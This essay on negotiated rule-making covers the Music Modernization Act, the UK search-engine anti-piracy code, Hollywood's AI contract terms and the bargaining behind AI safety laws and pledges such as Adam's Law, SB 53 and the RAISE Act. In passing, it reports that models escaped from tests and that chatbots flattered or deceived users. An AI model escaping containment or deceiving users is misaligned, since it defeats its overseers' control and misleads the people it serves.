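A service that could not find a song's owner could file a notice with the US Copyright Office, and it owed nothing until the owner appeared in the office's records. Services filed tens of millions of these notices. Owners, in turn, could sue over any song a service had failed to license. In 2017, Spotify agreed to pay $43.4 million to settle a class action, and on 29 December Wixen Music Publishing sued it for at least $1.6 billion, roughly the maximum statutory damages for 10,784 songs.

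Wixen was hurrying to beat a cut-off date in a bill that had reached Congress that month. The trade bodies for both publishers and streaming services supported the bill. The House passed it by 415 votes to none, and it became law in October 2018.

| Subject | Before | Under the Act | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Song by song | One blanket licence from 2021 | Services |
| Past unlicensed streams | Damages of up to $150,000 a song | Only the unpaid royalties, for suits filed from 2018, if the service had tried to find the owner | Services |
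| Royalties with no known owner | Stayed with the service | Go to a new collecting body | Songwriters and publishers |
| Cost of the collecting body | Agencies took a commission from publishers | Services pay | Songwriters and publishers |
| Official royalty rate | Judges weighed several policy aims | Judges estimate what a willing buyer and seller would agree | Songwriters and publishers |

Suppose a service owed $600 for streaming a song without a licence. Before the cut-off, the song's owner could threaten a claim for $150,000, but afterwards could collect only the $600. Publishers gave up that threat in exchange for a steady income and a body to collect it, the Mechanical Licensing Collective. The services paid $62 million for the collective's start-up and first year.

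The collective has done most of what the two sides wanted. In February 2021 the services gave it $424 million in old royalties that they had not matched to an owner, and by the end of 2024 the collective had paid out more than $2 billion.

The new rate standard has changed less. Judges applying the old standard had already raised the main rate to 15.1% of a service's revenue for 2022. The two sides agreed on the first rates under the new standard, and the main rate rises only to 15.35% by 2027.

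That settlement also let a service pay less on a subscription that combined music with another product. In March 2024 Spotify classed its Premium plan as such a bundle because the plan now included audiobooks, a change that *Billboard* estimated would cost songwriters and publishers about $150 million in a year. The collective sued. A judge dismissed the case in January 2025, finding that the rules allowed the change, but in September let the collective revise its claim.

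### The British search code

British rights holders first asked search engines for much more than they got. According to Out-Law's *Anti-piracy code of practice for search engines proposed by rights holder representatives*, they wanted search engines to drop any site that a court had found substantially infringing, promote licensed sites above others and keep advertising off pirate ones. The BPI, the record industry's trade body, had searched Google for each of the top 20 singles plus the word "mp3". On average, 16 of the first 20 links led to illegal copies.

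The talks continued on and off for three or four years. In October 2016 a group of MPs proposed a clause in the Digital Economy Bill that would let the government impose a code on search engines if they reached no agreement, PRS for Music reported. Peers took up the idea, and on 6 February 2017 a minister, Baroness Buscombe, told them that the government would "re-evaluate our options" if the talks failed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Economy Bill Debate* (2017). The parties agreed on the code three days later.

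Google, Microsoft's Bing, the BPI and the film studios' association signed an anti-piracy agreement. It aimed to remove links to infringing sites from the first page of search results and set targets for 1 June 2017, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Search engines and creative industries sign anti-piracy agreement* (2017). If the search engines missed the targets, the office would report to the Secretary of State and recommend further measures.

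The targets are secret. The published version of the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Code of Practice on Search and Copyright* describes only how the test works. Testers enter "neutral" searches, which name an artist or title without asking for a pirated copy, and count the results from sites that have drawn more than a set number of copyright complaints. The office blacked out that number and the required result. In response to a freedom of information request, it said that disclosure could help pirates get around the measures.

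Search engines also agreed to stop autocomplete suggestions from leading people to pirate sites and to remove advertisers that linked to infringing material. Rights holders promised to send complaints in a more usable form and to work on the ranking of their own sites. They accepted that any assessment would consider whether a legal source was available to searchers. Search engines also got a clause stating that nothing they did under the code would count as an admission that they knew of infringement or were liable for it.

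The search engines may have conceded very little. Google already used copyright complaints in its rankings, and it told EFF that the code would not change what it did. In EFF's view, the difference was that Google now did this under a threat of regulation.

Ministers soon weakened that threat. On 22 February peers asked for a reserve power in case the code failed or new search engines did not comply with it. Lord Foster warned that a later government would struggle to find a bill to which it could add the power. Buscombe refused, preferring to keep the arrangement "collaborative", according to Parallel Parliament.

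Outsiders cannot tell whether the search engines met the June targets, because the figures remain secret. Most of the public evidence comes from a signatory, the BPI, which said in 2020 that search engines had demoted 1,000 of the more than 9,000 pirate sites it had reported in 2019, and that the 1,000 had "virtually disappeared from Search". The BPI had reason to praise the code, since it was urging social media companies and online marketplaces to accept similar ones, but it would also have had reason to complain if search engines were ignoring the code.

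Overall piracy did not visibly fall. About 15% of British internet users had recently consumed content illegally in 2018, in line with the two previous years, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *IP Crime and Enforcement Report 2017/18* (2018). That survey covers every route to pirated material, so it is a poor test of a code that applies only to search results.

Similar agreements were slow to follow elsewhere. Ministers asked the UK Intellectual Property Office to develop voluntary measures for marketplaces, social media and digital advertising. The office's *Innovation and Growth Report 2018-19* (2019) counted that target as met because the office had held round tables and meetings. Social media platforms agreed to some measures in 2021. Since 2022 Google has removed court-blocked domains from its British results, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Delisted Thousands of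 ‘Music Piracy’ Domains*. Google did this voluntarily and without announcing it, and it is close to one of the rights holders' original demands.

### AI in the Hollywood contracts

The Writers Guild of America and the studios' alliance renegotiate a master contract every few years. In 2023 the guild asked for limits on AI, and the studios offered an annual meeting to discuss technology. The writers went on strike for 148 days, starting on 2 May. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined them in July and remained on strike until November.

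The writers' settlement established that AI cannot be an author. Studios may not treat AI-written text as source material, which would reduce a writer's credit and pay. They must tell writers if any material they hand over came from AI. They cannot require writers to use AI, though writers may use it with the studio's consent. The two sides did not agree on whether studios could train AI on old scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue that they could not.

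Actors won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital replica, a computer-generated version of a particular performer. They won weaker protection against "synthetic performers", which don't resemble any real person. A studio that wanted to use one in place of an actor had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. The studios remained free to use AI in most other work and could resume production.

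The 2026 renewals went much faster. Fortune (2026) reported that the writers had a deal within weeks, and the actors ratified theirs in June without a strike. Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three, although the studios had wanted a five-year contract with the writers, according to Screen Daily.

| Subject | 2023 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | AI cannot be an author, and studios must disclose AI material | Nothing major; the 2023 terms continue |
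| Training on scripts | Unresolved | Written notice if a studio licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and a right to request talks, including about pay |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and a chance to bargain | A condition that they bring something significant to a production, and arbitration if the two sides disagree |

In arbitration, the union can seek damages that "will not necessarily be limited to" what a human actor would have earned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so a studio that loses could owe more than the wage it saved. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that this matters because replicas and synthetic performers can do much the same things, but only replicas come with a duty to pay someone.

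The strikes of 2023 probably made the 2026 talks easier, because each side had learned how much a strike would hurt it. The writers' position may also have weakened. Michele Mulroney, the guild's western president, spoke of "industry contraction and runaway healthcare cost inflation" when she announced the result, and the guild's summary, WGA (2026), gives far more space to a projected $321 million for the health fund than to AI. Members would have been less willing to strike again if work was scarce. There is still little public evidence of how well studios have kept to the AI terms.

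### Litman's account of who pays

Jessica Litman, an American copyright scholar, studied what happens when Congress lets affected industries write the law. In *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History* (1987) and the book *Digital Copyright* (2001), Litman showed that Congress normally made copyright law this way for most of the twentieth century. Lawmakers or officials gathered the interested trades and told them to settle their differences, and Congress enacted the result.

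Litman found that in these laws each industry that took part in the negotiations obtained a detailed exception for its existing business, while the general rule, which favoured copyright owners, applied to everyone else. Film-makers took no part in the conferences that led to the 1909 Act, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held a film company liable for an unlicensed version of *Ben-Hur*.

Detailed terms also became outdated. The 1909 Act set the royalty for copying a song onto a piano roll or record at two cents, and the rate stayed there until 1978, while consumer prices rose about sevenfold. The Act also exempted coin-operated music machines, then a novelty in amusement arcades. Jukeboxes grew into a large business that for decades paid composers nothing for playing their songs.

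A later bargain became outdated sooner. Under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, makers of digital recorders agreed to pay a royalty and limit repeated copying, and record companies agreed not to sue over home taping. The deal did not cover computers, and in 1999 an appeals court ruled that an early portable MP3 player was outside the Act because it copied music from a computer. The Act therefore barely applied to the technology that changed the music business.

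The Music Modernization Act has some of the same faults. Publishers hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on the collective's board, and songwriters hold four. After a waiting period, the collective must divide unclaimed royalties among the owners it has identified, according to market share. The largest publishers therefore gain most when the collective fails to find a small songwriter, although they must pass at least half of the money to their own writers. The Act also left AM and FM radio stations free to play recordings without paying the performers. The dispute over those payments was old and could have prevented the bill from passing.

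Outsiders did change one part of it. An early version would have protected all recordings made before 1972 until 2067. Libraries and public-interest groups objected, and Senator Ron Wyden pressed for changes when the Senate leadership needed unanimous consent to pass the bill quickly. Under the final text, recordings from before 1923 entered the public domain in 2022 and others follow in stages. Outsiders have no such opportunity to change a private code. In its *Case Study* of the British search code, EFF complained that users had no part in the negotiations and could not read the text. EFF thought users might have protected search results that merely mention general-purpose software such as BitTorrent.

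Litman's history is weaker as evidence against negotiated rules in general. Broad laws written by legislators also become outdated, and Congress might have passed nothing without the industries' consent. Expiry dates also limit the harm an outdated rule can do. When a producer began promoting Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", in 2025, the actors' union could seek stronger terms on synthetic performers the following year because its contract was about to end. Songwriters, by contrast, had to wait 69 years for the two-cent rate to change.

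### What each side held

Each side may have agreed because the other held something it needed that only a joint deal could deliver. The music bargain fits this explanation well. Publishers could drop their lawsuits and services could pay for a collecting body, but neither could license songs whose owners nobody had found. Only Congress could do that, and it was unlikely to act while either industry objected.

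The search code fits this pattern poorly. Rights holders needed lower rankings for pirate sites, but search engines needed almost nothing from them except an end to the pressure for a law. A modest threat was enough because the code required little of Google beyond what it was already doing. The theory of legislative threats would predict this kind of deal when the threat is modest.

In Hollywood, studios and unions need each other partly because of labour law. American employers must bargain with a recognised union, and employees may strike together, whereas illustrators or novelists who jointly refused to license their work could face a competition lawsuit. Studios also cannot easily replace thousands of writers and actors at once.

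The explanation is also easy to fit to any deal afterward, since negotiators who sign have always received something. The Hollywood contracts allow a better test because the same parties, facing the same risk of a strike, bargained over several uses of AI. Studios still need writers to write scripts and actors to perform and be scanned, and the unions won rules about credit, consent and pay for that work. But studios usually own the copyright in existing scripts and can license them for AI training without asking the writer. After two rounds of talks, the writers' rights over training are limited to receiving a letter and having a discussion.

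## Bargaining over AI safety: who sits opposite the developers

Hollywood's writers won little on AI training because studios could license old scripts without asking them. People who might be hurt by an AI accident or a misused model are in an even weaker position, because developers need nothing from them.

### What rights holders have that the public lacks

A publisher can block a crawler, refuse a licence or sue, but a hospital patient harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack has no such options beforehand. The patient owns nothing the developer wanted, could not refuse the risk, and may never learn which model the attackers used.

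The number of people affected also makes bargaining harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that would cost 100 million people $500 each. The expected harm is $50 million. A publisher with a $50 million claim would hire lawyers and demand a seat at the talks. But each person's expected loss is only 50 cents, so nobody has a reason to negotiate, even if a $10 million safeguard would remove the risk. In the settlement inequality, L is as large as it is for the publisher, but there is no R to press the claim.

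Developers could not buy permission either, as they can from a novelist whose book they want to copy, because nobody can sell permission to endanger other people. Lawsuits after an accident help only in part, because victims must show that the model caused the harm, and a developer worth $20 billion could not pay in full for the $50 billion accident in the example.

The two sides' interests are less opposed over safety than over copyright, because developers and their staff face the same dangers as everyone else, and a disaster would be bad for business. But a developer that delays a release bears the whole cost of the delay and avoids only its own share of the harm. It may also lose customers to a rival that did not wait.

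### Safety promises with no opposing signatory

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were among them, and four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework that set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to do so by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

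No signatory represented the people exposed to the risks. Each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and the text provided no penalty.

About a dozen signatories had published a framework by March 2025. xAI published a draft in time but took another six months to finish it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI needed nobody's consent to make this change, whereas a studio that wants to change its AI terms has to go back to the union.

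By late 2026, developers' promise to publish safety frameworks had fared better than their promise to withhold dangerous models. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American think tank AEI. The voluntary promises probably made these laws easier to pass, since companies could hardly object to publishing what they had already agreed to publish. Developers still largely decide for themselves whether a model is too dangerous to release. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests, the European Commission could demand details under the AI Act, a right that the Seoul text gave nobody.

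Governments have continued to collect such pledges, including the Dumfries House Principles in Britain.

### The ballot measure on children and chatbots

An opposing party did appear in California over children's use of chatbots, where the harm has identifiable victims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, and at least seven families had filed such suits by March 2026. An organised group, the children's charity Common Sense Media, was also ready to negotiate.

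The charity Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a bill to keep minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, fearing that it could amount to a ban on minors using the technology. The charity blamed technology lobbyists in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* and proposed a ballot initiative, a law that Californians can pass by direct vote. OpenAI then proposed its own. CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organisation, reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while the charity's would have banned children from some AI systems. Under each proposal, the one with more "yes" votes would win.

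Both sides therefore had a reason to settle. OpenAI faced a public vote on strict rules while families were suing it, and the charity faced a well-funded rival measure that could confuse voters. On 9 January 2026 they merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the text required companies to estimate users' ages, stop advertising aimed at children, undergo independent audits and alert parents to signs of self-harm. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the charity gave up families' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the state's attorney general.

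Other child-safety groups objected to the terms and to how the two parties had negotiated them. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* quoted John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, who complained that the charity had negotiated alone, leaving out groups it had worked with on earlier bills. Bennett's group said the measure covered only "severe harms" and could miss emotional distress. Changing a voter-approved measure would also take a two-thirds vote in the legislature, which Bennett thought too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. In March a coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, writing that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules" (quoted by the privacy group EPIC, 2026).

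The sponsors halted the campaign, which had needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the ballot. Legislators then based SB 1119 on the measure's framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026 as Adam's Law.

| Subject | Ballot measure, January 2026 | Adam's Law, September 2026 |
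|---|---|---|
| Negotiators | OpenAI and Common Sense Media | Legislators, with at least five AI companies and many advocacy groups taking part |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and families for some violations |
| Later changes | Two-thirds of the legislature | An ordinary bill |

Families regained the right to sue, though companies won concessions. The July version let a child who had suffered actual harm sue over violations generally. The final law allows suits only over listed violations, including failures to make crisis referrals and notify parents, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The July version also switched off a chatbot's memory of past conversations by default for children. By August OpenAI (2026) was praising the bill for preserving "responsible uses of memory", which suggests legislators had softened that rule. Forlini (2026) reported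 in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the law because the company does not allow users under 18.

The private deal still influenced the result. OpenAI had accepted audits, age checks and parental controls in January, so it would have struggled to oppose them in a bill. Critics of the measure then won back some of what the charity had conceded, because legislators did not need OpenAI's agreement.

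### How SB 1047 became SB 53

Catastrophic risk had no equivalent of the Raine family. Small advocacy groups sponsored the California bills on the subject, but legislators did most of the bargaining. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The bill divided the industry, and almost every major company took a position, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models according to their size and cost instead of how people used them.

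Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report became the starting point for Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Developers kept pressing for less regulation. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating other regimes' requirements and said it intended to sign the EU's code. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

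New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The sponsors kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gained a state office to oversee developers.

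| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

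The governor's veto power gave developers an advantage in both California and New York, because a company that had lost in the legislature only had to persuade the governor. California's SB 53 also became a reference point for New York's law. A developer that already complied with SB 53 could accept the same duties in New York at little extra cost, and argue that anything stricter would create a patchwork of conflicting rules.

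Developers also had a fallback in Washington, where Republicans were proposing to stop states from regulating AI. Forlini recalls that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote sympathetically about a federal moratorium in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to a political fund that opposed state AI laws.

The people the RAISE Act protects will learn little from it directly. Its reporting rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The public cannot obtain the incident reports under the state's records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Residents will therefore depend on officials to act on the reports, and the oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026.

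The bargain may not be final. Hochul said the state could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 contained a similar requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

### Who could represent the people affected

Several kinds of organisation could sit opposite developers, each with a different source of leverage.

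| Representative | Leverage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | Ballot measures, publicity, support for victims' families | May settle without consulting other groups |
| Unions | Strikes and contracts | Speak for members, mainly about work |
| Insurers | Can refuse cover or set conditions for it | Little influence where nobody expects a successful lawsuit |
| State attorneys general | Investigations and lawsuits | Usually need an existing law and evidence of harm |
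| Regulators and public testing bodies | Technical expertise and, in some cases, fines | Depend on ministers for powers and money |

Attorneys general have made the broadest demands so far. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flattered or deceived users. They asked for 16 safeguards, including outside audits, recall procedures and the separation of safety decisions from revenue targets. The letter was not binding, but its signatories can sue under consumer protection law, and California put several of the demands into Adam's Law.

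Families' lawsuits have given child-safety campaigners a bargaining position close to that of rights holders. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, barred under-18s after several suits, and OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raine family sued. In a Florida case against Character.AI, a judge declined to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds, and the parties later settled. But these changes came after children had died, and lawsuits over a catastrophe would also come too late for the people it killed.

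Unions can bargain over AI in their own workplaces, as Hollywood's did, but employers who use AI seldom build the models. On Adam's Law, the teachers' union CFT was one of many groups lobbying legislators, and it asked them to forbid chatbots from simulating friendship or affection with children.

Insurers could in principle be stricter than any of these groups, because they pay when something goes wrong. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the insured company, which may make that company more careful. But a general exclusion does not reward a firm for adopting better safeguards, and the largest developers can often do without insurance. Insurers also have less influence where a state weakens victims' right to sue, because companies then have less liability to insure.

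### Whether safety should be up for negotiation

Critics of the ballot measure objected to more than its terms. They argued that bargaining gives people influence according to what they can withhold, while their interest in safety depends on what they stand to lose. A child, for example, has as much to lose as a publisher but nothing to withhold. The critics therefore argued that legislators should set safety rules, because voters who are absent from the talks can still remove legislators from office.

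Business groups agreed that the legislature was the better venue, for their own reasons. In a letter opposing an early version of SB 1119, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, praised the legislature as a place where, unlike on the ballot, "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table". The chamber had also been left out of OpenAI's deal.

Developers answer that legislators cannot write workable rules without technical help. OpenAI told *Fortune* that its part in the talks on Adam's Law was to explain how the latest models work. The chamber's letter offers some support for this. In it, the chamber pointed out that the bill required a risk assessment to include data from actual use, which a company cannot have for a chatbot it has not released. The chamber also asked for clearer definitions of privacy harm and discrimination, and the July version tied both to existing law,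 much as the chamber had suggested.

The same conversations gave companies a chance to narrow the rules. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state chatbot rules that exempted some of their main products. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for regulation, thinks companies have concluded that they cannot oppose every rule. Kak says in the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that the next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

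Developers' technical knowledge is a reason to consult them, but not to give them a veto. Legislators can take evidence from a company and then overrule it, as California's legislators did when they restored families' right to sue. They can also get expertise elsewhere, as Governor Newsom did from academics after he vetoed SB 1047. The hardest case is knowledge that only the developer has, such as how a model behaved in unpublished tests. Legislators can compel developers to disclose it, but a voluntary working group cannot.

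Adam's Law also shows that moving an issue to a legislature does not end the bargaining. Five companies took part, and a source familiar with the talks told *Fortune* that there were "moments of intense negotiation". But unlike a negotiated code, the law did not need any company's agreement, and the final votes were 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly.

### The Manchester Compact

The British government is now seeking an agreement between states on AI safety. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" of a global deal on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

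The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

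The parties would be governments, and developers would not necessarily sign, although Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before the announcement and planned to speak to OpenAI's. The government has asked companies to be transparent and offered them testing by its AI Security Institute, which will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government has announced no seat for unions, consumers or other affected groups, so governments would have to represent them.

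Governments have more power over developers than any campaign group, but their interests do not always match the public's. The United States and China belong to the G20 and are home to most leading developers, so either may put its own industry first. G20 declarations are also not binding, and because the group works by consensus, one reluctant member could weaken the text, much as TelstraClear blocked New Zealand's code.

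The government has not said what would happen to a developer, or a country, that ignored the Compact. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers want international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law, so the threat of British legislation is distant. The same announcement promised tougher fines for essential services and data centres that break cybersecurity rules, but none for AI developers.

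Burnham's strongest argument may be fear of the technology. The AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If governments believe this, they all have a reason to agree, because an uncontrolled system could harm any of them. But each would still prefer that the others' developers slow down first. To overcome that, the Compact would need a way to check compliance, and its third aim, independent checks on developers, comes closest to providing one.
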